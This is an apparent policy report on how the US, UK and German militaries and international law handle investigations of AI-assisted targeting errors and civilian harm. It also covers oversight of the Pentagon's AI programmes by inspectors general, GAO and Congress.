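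The commander's list of questions matters a great deal when an incident involves AI. If it asks only whether the analyst followed the checklist, the officer can answer completely without discovering that the model's training data included no snow. The commander may also have made the decision to rely on the software, and so be reluctant to ask about it. A standing order could require every such list to ask about the system's version, its test results and any earlier complaints about it.

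### The civilian harm assessment

The Department of Defense requires a combatant command (a headquarters that runs US operations in a region or field) to open an assessment promptly when it has information that an attack may have caused civilian casualties. The command may order an investigation instead. Each commander sets the criteria for assessing damage to civilian property alone, which might cover the destruction of a hospital but not a broken wall.

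A civilian harm assessment cell, or another unit that the commander chooses, first compares the report with earlier reports and with records of operations. It has to search a wide enough area and period to include any US operation that might be responsible. This requirement addresses a failing in the Iraq and Syria files, where officers rejected allegations because no logged strike matched. Another failing in those files is addressed by a rule that people who took part in the event may not assess it. If the reviewers find no operation that could have caused the harm, they can recommend closing the case, but the commander or a delegate has to approve.

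In the full assessment, reviewers decide whether US operations more likely than not harmed civilians. Under the instruction, this standard is met if there is reason to believe that civilians died and no stronger reason to believe that they did not. Reviewers do not need imagery to meet it, so an officer who had witnesses but no footage could no longer dismiss an allegation merely because the footage was missing.

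An assessment uses the same numerical standard as a command investigation but applies it to a different question, so it can conclude that a strike killed four people without concluding that anybody did wrong. The report should give the number of dead and injured, or a range, along with the causes and any lessons. The assessment can lead to condolences, a change in operations or an investigation. If new information could change the result, the command must reopen the assessment or open an investigation. If credible information suggests that a crime caused the deaths or injuries, the assessors must stop, preserve the evidence and notify criminal investigators.

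Assessments have no fixed deadline. They must be prompt and "timely", and commanders may set their own time limits, which a unit can ask to extend. Unlike in a safety investigation, witnesses are not promised confidentiality. An operator who contributed to a drone crash can therefore speak more freely than one who contributed to bombing the wrong house, although the bombing is probably more important to understand.

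### The British service inquiry

The British armed forces investigate their most serious accidents through a service inquiry under the Armed Forces Act 2006. A senior authority, usually the head of the Defence Safety Authority in major safety cases, convenes a panel. The panel can require witnesses to attend. It makes findings on the balance of probabilities and recommends how to prevent a repeat, but does not assign blame. The forces generally cannot use what a witness tells the panel against that witness in disciplinary proceedings, unless the witness lied.

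| Review | Who opens it | Standard of proof | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US safety investigation | The service concerned | Professional judgement | Set by the service |
| US command investigation | A commander | More likely than not | Set by the commander |
| US civilian harm assessment | A combatant command | More likely than not | None fixed, though the command may set one |
| British service inquiry | A senior authority outside the panel | More likely than not | Set for each inquiry |

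The ministry publishes many of these reports with some passages removed, whereas the Americans withhold the privileged part of a safety investigation and release a separate account of some accidents. The British arrangement has an advantage for AI because a single panel can hear protected testimony from the operator, examine the software and explain to the public how the two relate. However, such a panel is too slow and expensive to convene every time a model mislabels a lorry.

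JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, is meant to catch smaller problems earlier. It requires defence organisations to manage an AI system's risks throughout its life and makes named senior officers responsible for this. It works alongside the existing safety arrangements and has no inquiry panel of its own. A British military AI failure is therefore most likely to reach a service inquiry the way a mechanical failure does, after someone has died or an aircraft has crashed.

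### What remains of the American civilian harm system

The American rules are still in force in 2026, but most of the people who applied them have gone. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed closing or sharply reducing the centre, and the Army also proposed scrapping the civilian harm instruction. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, according to an evaluation by the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026). The June 2026 memorandum on casualty figures still cites the instruction as applicable.

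The inspector general found that offices had begun dismantling the system anyway. The committee in charge of it had not met since December 2024. One command had largely given up its specialist staff and functions by March 2025, and the Army stopped paying for a shared database that was on track to enter use that October. The database was supposed to support three of the centre's nine legal purposes.

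According to The Intercept, which drew on an unreleased Pentagon report, the centre shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and the team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. Officials said in July 2026 that the centre had not recovered. Officials also said that its remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

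The Pentagon disputes part of this account. The Joint Staff wanted the inspector general to write that offices "continue to meet their statutory requirements", but the inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had supplied no further evidence for its objections. The policy chief rejected a recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law, and said that reviews of the centre and the policy were under way. Crootof (2026), a law professor, writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon scrapped the policies and shut the institutions. This overstates what happened to the rules, which a future secretary could apply without writing new ones, but it is close to the truth about the staff.

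In May 2026, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions against Iran, the head of Central Command knew of one active civilian casualty investigation. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. An investigation comes after an assessment and is more extensive, so the figure does not show how many assessments were open. Still, a team of one could hardly have worked through hundreds of allegations, even at one a day.

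Some functions have survived. The Pentagon still counts civilian deaths and acknowledged 153 for 2025, excluding its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that criticism might lead to a partial restoration of the program. The next month, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the effort, according to Allam and Rose (2026) in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

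The centre has also built a prototype AI assistant that analyses data about civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise, it cut the time taken to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent. The assistant could help planners avoid a school, but it is much less useful after a strike, when someone has to phone a witness or find out why the school was on the target list.

### Which AI failures the definitions catch

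Suppose software proposes a warehouse as a target from a three-year-old image, an analyst approves it, and the strike kills a family that moved in after the image was taken. An allegation would bring the strike under the civilian harm rules, and the assessors should document the cause. They may well write "misidentification" and look no further than the analyst, because the analyst made the decision. To discover that the image was old, they have to ask what the software displayed and why the analyst believed it.

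Crootof explains that victims of an accident have no legal remedy if nobody acted wilfully and the state broke no international rule. She proposes a separate mechanism to compensate them. Until one exists, the administrative review may be the only process that explains their loss.

Which review takes place can also depend on who was hurt. Crootof cites the destroyer USS John S. McCain, where a confusing navigation interface led to an accident that killed ten sailors in 2017. Their deaths alone made it a Class A mishap, and safety investigators examined the design of the controls. If an equally confusing targeting screen led a crew to kill ten foreign civilians, the case would normally go to civilian harm assessors, who are less likely to include an expert on screen design. A commander can bring in such an expert, but the rules do not require it.

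Near misses usually don't trigger a review. If the analyst notices a child's bicycle outside the warehouse and cancels the strike, there is no damage to determine a mishap class and no casualty to assess. A commander could still order an investigation, and the services have voluntary channels for reporting hazards, but the civilian harm rules don't require a report. The unit may even count the episode as a success because the human check worked, although the software will propose the next warehouse in the same way.

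A slow decline in accuracy is even harder to report, because there is no single event. If a model identifies 95 of every 100 vehicles correctly in January and one fewer each month, it will identify 84 correctly in December, and its errors will have more than tripled, from 5 to 16. Yet analysts may not have seen anything unusual on any particular day. Definitions of an incident that require an accident or injury will not cover this decline until an error causes one, and the review will then probably concentrate on that one error.

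The rules can also treat the effects of one shared fault as separate accidents. If the same software error destroys 30 drones at 30 bases, and each drone cost $50,000, the total loss is $1.5 million. A single accident of that size would be in Class B, but 30 separate accidents are all in Class D, where the investigation is much lighter. Each base may then conclude that its loss was an isolated failure.

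The civilian harm instruction offers a partial answer, since an assessment may cover a series of operations over a long period. A command could use this to examine every strike that relied on one version of a model, but it would have difficulty finding those strikes. The minimum data that the Department of Defense requires for each case includes the munition, the type of targeting and the units and platforms involved, but not the decision-support software or its version. Even if the abandoned database had gone into service with the required fields, an officer could not have used them to identify the strikes that shared a model, though adding the two missing fields would cost little.

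### The definition in NSPM-11

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, remedying and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage" of AI systems. The definition includes technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks. Spillage is the escape of sensitive information into a system not cleared to hold it.

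This definition resembles the one used in computer security, where an incident is something that happens to a system and the response ends when the system works again. It has advantages for AI. It sets no minimum cost and requires no injury, so it covers a model whose accuracy falls by a point a month, which the mishap classes and the civilian harm rules both miss. It also covers a fault spread over 30 bases as easily as a fault at one, and it covers a near miss if a malfunction caused it.

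The definition does not mention harm to civilians. A malfunction that killed people would count because the system's performance had degraded, but the deaths would not strengthen the case for a response. More seriously, the definition misses cases where a system contributes to a disaster while performing exactly as it did in testing. The software that proposed the warehouse correctly read an old image. A model with a known error rate of 5 per cent will be wrong about 50 times in 1,000 without degrading. The definition also excludes automation bias, because the analyst's attention has declined rather than the software's performance.

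The memorandum does not mention civilians, and the definition gives engineers who find a fault no reason to ask whom it may have hurt. They could restore the model to its original accuracy and close the incident without anyone examining the strikes it influenced. Leaving civilians to the civilian harm rules would be reasonable if both processes worked and passed cases to each other, but the civilian harm side currently has few staff to receive a case.

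The published memorandum also never uses "AI incident response" outside its list of definitions, so it sets no duty to report an incident, no deadline and no body to receive the report. It does order officials to write a classified annex and a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, each within 90 days. Either document could use the term. Any reporting rules that use it should make suspected harm to civilians a trigger, whether or not the software's performance has changed. They should also require engineers who confirm a fault to send the civilian harm assessors a list of the strikes in which units used the affected version.

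## Investigating a suspected violation of law

Governments set up safety investigations and civilian harm assessments under their own laws and policies, and can let them shrink, as the Pentagon has. But treaties can oblige a state to investigate a possible violation of IHL, whatever its policy. This obligation is firmest for deliberate crimes. AI errors are seldom deliberate, so lawyers often disagree about whether the state has to investigate them at all.

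### Where the duty comes from

No international body routinely supervises how armies fight. In *The duty to investigate in situations of armed conflict*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden, Tan (2022) argues that this leaves supervision to each state, which has promised in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 to "respect and ensure respect" for their rules. A state cannot supervise its forces without knowing what they did, so the promise implies some kind of investigation, but it doesn't specify what a state must investigate or how.

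The clearest duty concerns grave breaches, a fixed list of the worst violations that includes torture and wilful killing. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Conventions, added deliberate attacks that kill or seriously injure civilians to the list. States must search for anyone alleged to have committed or ordered a grave breach, and must either bring them before their own courts or hand them over to another state that has made out a case against them. The word "investigate" does not appear in the provisions, but Tan points out that searching for a culprit without investigating would be meaningless. The duty also covers the breach itself, so if soldiers find the body of a prisoner who appears to have been executed, their state must investigate even without a suspect.

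Grave breaches exist only in wars between states. Rule 158 of the Red Cross's study of customary law covers other war crimes, including those in civil wars. It requires states to investigate war crimes that their nationals or armed forces may have committed, or that may have taken place on their territory, and to prosecute the suspects if appropriate.

The Conventions are vaguer about violations that are not crimes. States must take "measures necessary for the suppression" of these, which might mean an investigation or just better training. Many AI errors would be violations of this kind. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but Bo and colleagues note that international law does not make it a crime to neglect precautions. An analyst who approves an alert without looking at the image may therefore cause the state to break the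 law without committing a war crime.

Under human rights law, a death can trigger a duty to investigate even when no crime is suspected. In *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had to investigate killings involving its soldiers in Basra, despite the dangerous conditions there. It is hard to say how far this law applies abroad. In 2021 the court held that a state generally has no jurisdiction over the victims of active fighting abroad, though it may still have a duty to investigate. The court took a wider view of jurisdiction in its 2025 ruling on Russian attacks in Ukraine. The United States denies that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights binds it outside its own territory.

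A state is also responsible for violations by its armed forces and owes reparation for them. A government cannot tell whether it owes reparation until it has established the facts, although the rule does not explicitly require it to investigate.

The International Criminal Court gives states a further incentive to investigate. It can take up a case only if the state is inactive, or is unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely. Signs of unwillingness include proceedings that shield a suspect or are delayed without good reason. In 2020 the court's prosecutor found a reasonable basis to believe that British soldiers had committed war crimes in Iraq, but closed the examination because it had not established that Britain was shielding them. This incentive applies only to suspected crimes, so it gives a government little reason to investigate a software error.

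| Source of the duty | What it covers | Does it reach an AI error that nobody intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Grave breaches provisions | The worst crimes, in wars between states | Only while a crime remains plausible |
| Customary law on war crimes | All war crimes, in any armed conflict | Only while a crime remains plausible |
| Duty to suppress other violations | Every other breach of the Conventions | Perhaps, if the error led to a breach |
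| Human rights law | Deaths within the state's jurisdiction | Yes, where it applies |
| State responsibility | Any breach by the armed forces | Indirectly, because the state may owe reparation |
| International Criminal Court | Crimes within its jurisdiction | Hardly |

### How far lawyers dispute it

Hardly anyone disputes the duty to investigate grave breaches, but states often neglect it. Prosecutions remain the exception, according to *Subsequent practice in the ICRC's updated Commentary on GC IV*, a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The Red Cross's updated commentary concludes that this neglect has not reduced the duty to a permission to prosecute, and that the obligation remains unconditional.

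Authors disagree about what the law requires for lesser violations. Tan reports that some find no general duty to investigate violations of IHL. Others think any duty must be narrower than the one in human rights law, because no army could investigate every death in a war. A third group accepts the duty for war crimes and treats the remaining violations separately.

State practice has not settled how much investigation the law requires. Michael Schmitt concluded that the states he studied did more than the law required, while Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany studied the same states and concluded that they did less. Tan observes that each side used the practice to confirm its own reading of the treaties. A government that would rather not investigate an AI error can therefore find respectable legal support, so national regulations should include a duty to investigate rather than rely on international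 law for one.

The treaties also give little guidance on how much information triggers the duty. The source of an allegation appears not to matter, so a victim or a campaign group can trigger an investigation just as another state can. A state also may not wait for an allegation if its own information points to a grave breach. Tan finds the Conventions more specific about people in custody. A state that holds prisoners of war or civilian internees must open an official inquiry into any death whose cause is unknown, even if nobody suspects a crime.

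A similar rule would suit AI because outsiders can see as little of a targeting system as of a prison camp, and in both cases the armed force holds most of the evidence. A regulation could require an inquiry whenever a civilian died after an AI system's recommendation or attack and the unit could not explain the death. The families would not have to allege a violation first.

### From allegation to investigation

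Guideline 6 of the Geneva Academy and Red Cross guidelines covers the assessment, in which a military or civilian authority decides what to do with a report. Suppose that software proposes a white van as a target, an analyst approves it and a missile kills five people. A local aid group alleges that the van was an ambulance. The authority would then go through three steps:

1. It checks whether the allegation is credible, for instance by comparing the time and place with the strike log and examining the group's photographs.
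2. If it knows too little to decide, it gathers more facts. It might obtain the system's log, ask the analyst what the screen showed and find out whether a clinic owned the van.
3. It opens a criminal investigation, opens an administrative one or takes no further action.

The guidelines call for a criminal investigation if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone committed a war crime. If the circumstances merely "suggest" a non-criminal violation, the authority should open an administrative investigation.

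A credible allegation is a much lower threshold than reasonable grounds. The aid group's allegation is credible if a missile hit that street at that time and the photographs show a stretcher in the wreckage. Those facts don't give reasonable grounds to believe the analyst committed a war crime, because they don't show what the analyst knew. A message in which the analyst called the van an ambulance before approving the strike probably would. An authority that demands reasonable grounds at the first step will reject almost every allegation from outside, since the evidence of what people knew is in the military's own files.

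The next step depends on what the authority finds in those files. If the analyst approved 40 targets in four minutes without opening the images, that suggests a failure to take precautions and warrants at least an administrative investigation. If a commander told analysts to stop checking vehicles, investigators should examine the order before the analyst's conduct. If the analyst checked carefully but the software showed an image of a different van, the analyst may have done nothing wrong, but someone still has to find out why the software showed the wrong image.

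The type of investigation may also have to change. An administrative investigator who finds evidence of a war crime should hand the case over, as American civilian harm assessors must. Cases may also need to go the other way, which is easier to forget. When a prosecutor drops a case because nobody had criminal intent, the matter can seem closed even though no one has asked whether the state broke the law or whether the software is safe to use. A regulation could require prosecutors to send every such case back to the assessing authority.

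### What a proper investigation requires

Guidelines 7 to 15 cover how to investigate. The main standards are independence, thoroughness, promptness and transparency. They apply more strictly to criminal investigations, in which suspects also keep their rights to silence and to a lawyer. Administrative investigators have more freedom and can use a procedure proportionate to the incident.

Independence means that the people under investigation cannot influence the result. *Whose perception of justice?* (2021), an article in the Red Cross's journal, argues that a state must consider the special features of military institutions and whether the affected communities will perceive the process as just. Loyalty within a unit is one obstacle to independence. The article cites evidence that soldiers protected one another after Baha Mousa, an Iraqi civilian, died in British custody, and after alleged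 war crimes by Australian forces in Afghanistan. It accepts that the commander of the unit involved can sometimes investigate, provided that the investigation as a whole is effective. That is reasonable for a minor incident, such as damage to a fence, but not for one in which five people died.

When a case involves AI, investigators also need to be independent of those who built, bought and approved the system. A military detective may have no connection with the analyst's unit but rely entirely on the supplier's engineers to explain the log. Those engineers have an interest in finding that the analyst misread the screen, much as the unit has an interest in blaming the software. The investigating body therefore needs its own specialist or one from another part of government.

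A thorough investigation examines the test results, the training data and any complaints made before the strike. Investigators should also run the stored version of the model on the same images, many times if its output varies between runs. If the model identifies the van as military in 30 per cent of runs, a single rerun has a 70 per cent chance of not reproducing the error, and investigators might wrongly conclude that the software could not have made it.

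The guidelines do not define promptness as a number of days because a suitable deadline depends on the case. Even in a war, investigators can secure a server within hours, but they may have to wait months to visit the site safely.

Transparency requires the state to tell victims' families and the public enough for them to judge whether it investigated properly. Governments can have good reasons to keep some details of a weapon secret, and suppliers will want to protect trade secrets. But without publishing any code, a government could disclose that software proposed the van as a target, that the image showed a different vehicle, and that units have stopped using that version of the software.

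The guidelines also call for inquiry into policies that may have led to a violation and into systemic issues, meaning causes that could lead to further incidents no matter who is on duty. If one analyst approved 40 targets in four minutes, that analyst may be the problem, but if analysts on every shift did the same, investigators should look for a quota, a staff shortage or an interface that makes approval too easy. A colonel is poorly placed to judge a quota that the minister approved, so a judge or a public commission may have to run the inquiry.

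### American and German procedures

In the United States, the main rules are in Department of Defense Directive 2311.01. VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, traces it to 1974, when the department reacted to atrocities by US troops in Vietnam, such as the My Lai massacre. The current version, from 2020, requires forces to report possible violations promptly, investigate them thoroughly and take corrective action where appropriate.

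The unit commander usually makes the first decision about whether there is credible information about a possible violation. But a commander whose unit fired the missile has an incentive to judge the information not credible. Australia reduces this risk by requiring commanders to report doubtful cases to a defence investigative authority. Tan notes that other personnel with a reasonable suspicion can report to that authority directly.

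Changes to the American definitions of a reportable incident have been slow to reach military commands. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that Africa Command was using outdated definitions and so might not learn of some alleged violations. The Department of Defense Inspector General recommended that Central Command update its regulation to match the 2020 directive. If the Pentagon added AI failures to the directive, it would have to check that every command had changed its regulation too.

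Since December 2023, independent prosecutors in the US military called special trial counsel, who are outside the chain of command, have decided whether to prosecute murder and manslaughter. Commanders still handle dereliction of duty, which is a more likely charge against an analyst who carelessly approved a target.

Germany leaves soldiers' crimes to civilian prosecutors. The Federal Public Prosecutor General handles suspected war crimes, and German law generally obliges prosecutors to investigate when there are sufficient factual indications of a crime. A commander therefore cannot decide that a case isn't worth pursuing.

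This system was tested after 4 September 2009, when a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that insurgents had seized near Kunduz in Afghanistan. American aircraft dropped the bombs, which killed scores of people, including civilians. Klein had relied on an informant who reported that only insurgents were at the scene. The federal prosecutor opened a formal investigation in March 2010 and closed it that April because Klein had believed that no civilians were there. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the duty to investigate, although military police under Klein's overall command had taken part in the early inquiries.

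If Klein had relied on software, the result would probably have been the same. A prosecutor outside the chain of command could judge Klein's conduct independently, but could not prosecute a war crime without the necessary intent. It is also not a prosecutor's job to recommend how a headquarters should check its sources. An American command investigation can make such recommendations even when no one suspects a crime, but the commander who orders it also decides which questions it covers. For AI, it would be sensible to combine the German prosecutor with an administrative investigator who also comes from outside the commander's unit.

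### When nobody intended the error

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. A machine cannot be guilty of a crime. It would be hard to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine they could not understand, and victims who tried to sue the programmers would also face legal obstacles. Yet states have a duty to prosecute serious violations of IHL and to provide reparations. Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control.

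The argument is weaker for decision-support systems, because investigators can ask the person who approved the target why they did so. But an analyst who sincerely trusted the software had no more intent to kill civilians than the operator of an autonomous weapon. In either case, the assessing authority might conclude that there are no reasonable grounds to believe anyone committed a war crime, and record the deaths as an accident.

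An attack that hits civilians by accident may still violate IHL if the attackers failed to take feasible precautions. Bo and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to establish whether unintended harm amounts to a breach, partly because states disagree about what the law requires of people who use autonomous weapons. An assessor should therefore record separately whether there may have been a crime and whether there may have been any other violation. Otherwise, readers are likely to take a finding of no crime to mean that there was no violation.

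Kevin Jon Heller objects that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human soldier. Real soldiers misperceive things and panic, and courts rarely convict them for honest mistakes. Human Rights Watch accepts that people commit violations, sometimes terrible ones, but replies that people can understand and face the consequences of their actions, which a machine cannot. Heller's comparison shows that part of the accountability gap existed before AI. But the comparison doesn't help much if one model makes the same mistake in hundreds of units, which no single soldier could do.

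**Command responsibility** is one of the two doctrines that West considers sufficient to close the gap. A commander can be criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A drone is not legally a subordinate, and if the analyst had no criminal intent, there may be no crime to hold the commander responsible for. The doctrine works better when soldiers deliberately misuse a system and their commander ignores reports of the misuse.

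**Recklessness** would cover someone who knew of a serious risk to civilians and took it without justification. In the 2003 *Galić* case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Bo and colleagues point out that the unpredictability of autonomous weapons has revived this old dispute, which remains unsettled.

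A known error rate makes the dispute harder to settle. Suppose that 5 per cent of the vehicles a system proposes as targets are civilian, and that a commander who knows this orders 100 strikes without further checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of hitting no civilian vehicles is about 0.6 per cent. Yet the commander could truthfully say before each strike that the vehicle was probably military. A court that examined one strike might therefore find an honest mistake, while a court that examined all 100 might find that the commander had knowingly accepted about five attacks on civilian vehicles. The second approach seems closer to the commander's actual decision, which was to use the system 100 times.

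Recklessness still requires the person to be aware of the risk. An analyst who never thought about it was negligent at most, and international criminal law seldom punishes negligence. National military law can, for example as dereliction of duty in the United States, but punishing the analyst may do little to fix the software.

**State responsibility** doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. West relies on it, as do Bo and colleagues, who see it as complementing criminal responsibility rather than replacing it. A Dutch court, for example, held the state liable for the attack at Chora without convicting anyone. Such cases are rare. State immunity often prevents foreign victims from suing a state in their own courts, and their government may be unwilling to take up the claim or have no international court that can hear it.

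**Systemic investigation**, which the Geneva Academy and Red Cross guidelines favour, examines what went wrong even if nobody was at fault. Tan's account of the law supports this approach for lesser violations, where the main purpose of investigating is to secure future compliance. This kind of investigation best suits an error nobody foresaw, because investigators can recommend withdrawing the software without proving what anyone intended. But families may reasonably feel that a list of technical recommendations is a poor answer to five deaths, particularly if the state pays no compensation and publishes little.

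Human Rights Watch is right on one point: none of these replies provides a criminal conviction for a first error that nobody could have foreseen. But once an investigation has identified the fault, a commander who receives the finding and keeps using the same version in the same conditions can no longer call the next error unforeseeable, and may be reckless. This gives commanders a reason to avoid reading such findings, so the investigating body should send them to every unit that uses the software and record the date each commander received them.

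## Answering a request from inspectors, auditors, legislators or courts

Inspectors, audit offices, legislators and courts can start a review by asking for one, even if no weapon has malfunctioned and nobody suspects a crime. The main threshold is whether the person asking has a right to an answer. A commander who avoids reading an investigation's findings may still have to explain that choice to an auditor. The table covers the United States. Many other democracies have similar bodies with different powers.

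| Who asks | Power to obtain documents | Access to classified material | Usual duration | Does the answer bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary or senior commander | Can order subordinates to hand them over | Whatever the post allows | Days to months | Yes, once the requester turns it into an order |
| Inspector general | Right to the department's records, and can subpoena outsiders | Broad, but the secretary can block some inquiries | About a year | No |
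| GAO, the audit office of Congress | Right to the department's records, and can sue for them | Broad, with exceptions for some intelligence work | One to two years | No |
| Congressional committee | Can subpoena | Members and cleared staff, often in closed session | A day for a hearing, months for a written report, a year or more for an inquiry | Only if Congress legislates |
| Court | Can order disclosure | Judges can often inspect it, but the government may claim that it is a state secret | Often years | Yes, the parties to the case |
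| Member of the public | Legal right to ask, which a court can enforce | None | 20 working days by law, often far longer | The department must release what the law requires, but need not change anything |

### Ministers and senior commanders

A minister or senior commander can get an answer fastest because subordinates have to obey. After reading about another country's problems, a commander could ask every unit for its false-alert rate, have the figures within a week and ground a system the day they arrive.

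The weakness of a requested review is that the person who asks for it may already have an answer in mind. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth cited an internal review when ordering deep cuts to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The order ended the office's contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Thirteen months after the order, GAO published an outside assessment of its effects.

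### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside a department but reports to both its head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena documents and testimony from people outside the government, which is useful when a supplier holds the logs. The secretary can stop an inquiry that touches on sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets, as a review of AI targeting easily could. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to give reasons.

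The president can also remove an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Inspectors can also narrow their own questions. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2025) governance and acquisition of AI ended up covering only strategy and policy. The inspectors had found that these still needed work, and left the buying and development of AI products for a possible later evaluation. That order was reasonable, but it meant nobody had yet inspected how the office bought its software.

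The evaluation marked one recommendation "closed", which means that inspectors have verified the correction. It marked another "resolved", which means only that managers have agreed to make the correction or have proposed another way to deal with the problem. Managers can also reject a recommendation outright, as the Pentagon's policy chief did over the civilian harm rules.

### From request to recommendation at GAO

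GAO is further from the Pentagon because it belongs to Congress, and its head normally serves a 15-year term. An audit goes through four main steps:

1. Congress requires a review by law, a committee asks for one in the report that accompanies a bill, or individual members write a letter. GAO gives priority to legal mandates and committee requests.
2. GAO settles the questions, then collects documents and interviews officials. If the department withholds records, GAO can make a formal demand and eventually sue, though the president can block a suit in some circumstances. GAO has hardly ever gone to court.
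3. The department comments on a draft and identifies anything too sensitive to publish.
4. GAO publishes the report. The head of the department has 180 days to tell Congress what it has done about the recommendations, and GAO tracks each one on its website.

In its report on the defence bill for the 2021 fiscal year, a House committee asked for an assessment of the Pentagon's resources and plans for AI. GAO responded with *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for which it examined nine strategies and plans and surveyed the whole department. It issued a restricted report in February 2022 and a public version that March. GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of its AI activities left out the classified ones.

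The Pentagon accepted all seven recommendations, and GAO had closed six of them as implemented by August 2026. The seventh was for the department to define who does what when its organisations work together on AI. Officials promised a directive, but GAO could not impose a deadline. The officials missed their own date and then had to revise the plan after a reorganisation in August 2025. They now expect to finish by April 2027, five years after the report.

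The status of a closed recommendation can also mislead. GAO asked for a plan for a shared AI development platform called the Joint Common Foundation. The Pentagon later dropped the platform and adopted alternatives, and GAO counted the recommendation as implemented. That seems fair, since the alternatives met the need, but a reader who saw only the word "implemented" might think the platform existed.

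Auditors can see far more than the public can. Two senators requested GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit that ran from October 2024 to April 2026. Officials showed GAO a classified list of more than 200 Pentagon AI activities, and GAO chose four for close study. It found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which contract terms secure rights to data. All four agencies agreed to start doing so.

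### Three posts out of ten

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which a Senate committee requested in 2024 and GAO published in October 2026, covers "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. By February 2026, the division in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Oliverio (2026) reported the same figure in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the department was restructuring it.

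EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports GAO's finding that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. Seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, but three did not know whether anyone would. Four had not identified any operational risks. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher, so the sample is small, and GAO warned against generalising from it. Still, a slow decline in a system's accuracy is likely to go unnoticed if nobody monitors its outputs.

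GAO recommended writing a charter for the council and addressing the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on similar problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, which makes it hard to know how many people it needs.

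### Cuts to operational testing

The other major audit of 2026 examined the testing office that Hegseth had cut. It matters here because anyone investigating an AI weapon needs the weapon's test results. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the cuts reduced the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They saw a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults.

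Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in May 2025 and later removed 90, some because the military had cancelled or merged them and others because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. If it added none, 83 programmes remained, but the number of programmes per civilian post still doubled, from about 1.4 to 2.8.

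In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track for prototypes and rapid fielding, Defense News reported. Officers feared that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid legally required testing. AI systems are natural candidates for it because commanders want them quickly.

The report contains no comments from the Pentagon. In his order, Hegseth had called the abolished functions redundant or not required by law, and projected savings of $300 million a year. By June 2026 the office was analysing its workload because members of Congress had asked about it.

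### Hearings, mandated reports and inquiries

A congressional committee can subpoena officials and documents, but the majority usually decides whether it does. NOTUS reported in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that, during the Iran war, leaders of the House Armed Services Committee lacked a clear understanding of how the military was using AI. The committee's chair, Mike Rogers, told the outlet, "My plate is full already, I'm not looking for detail like that."

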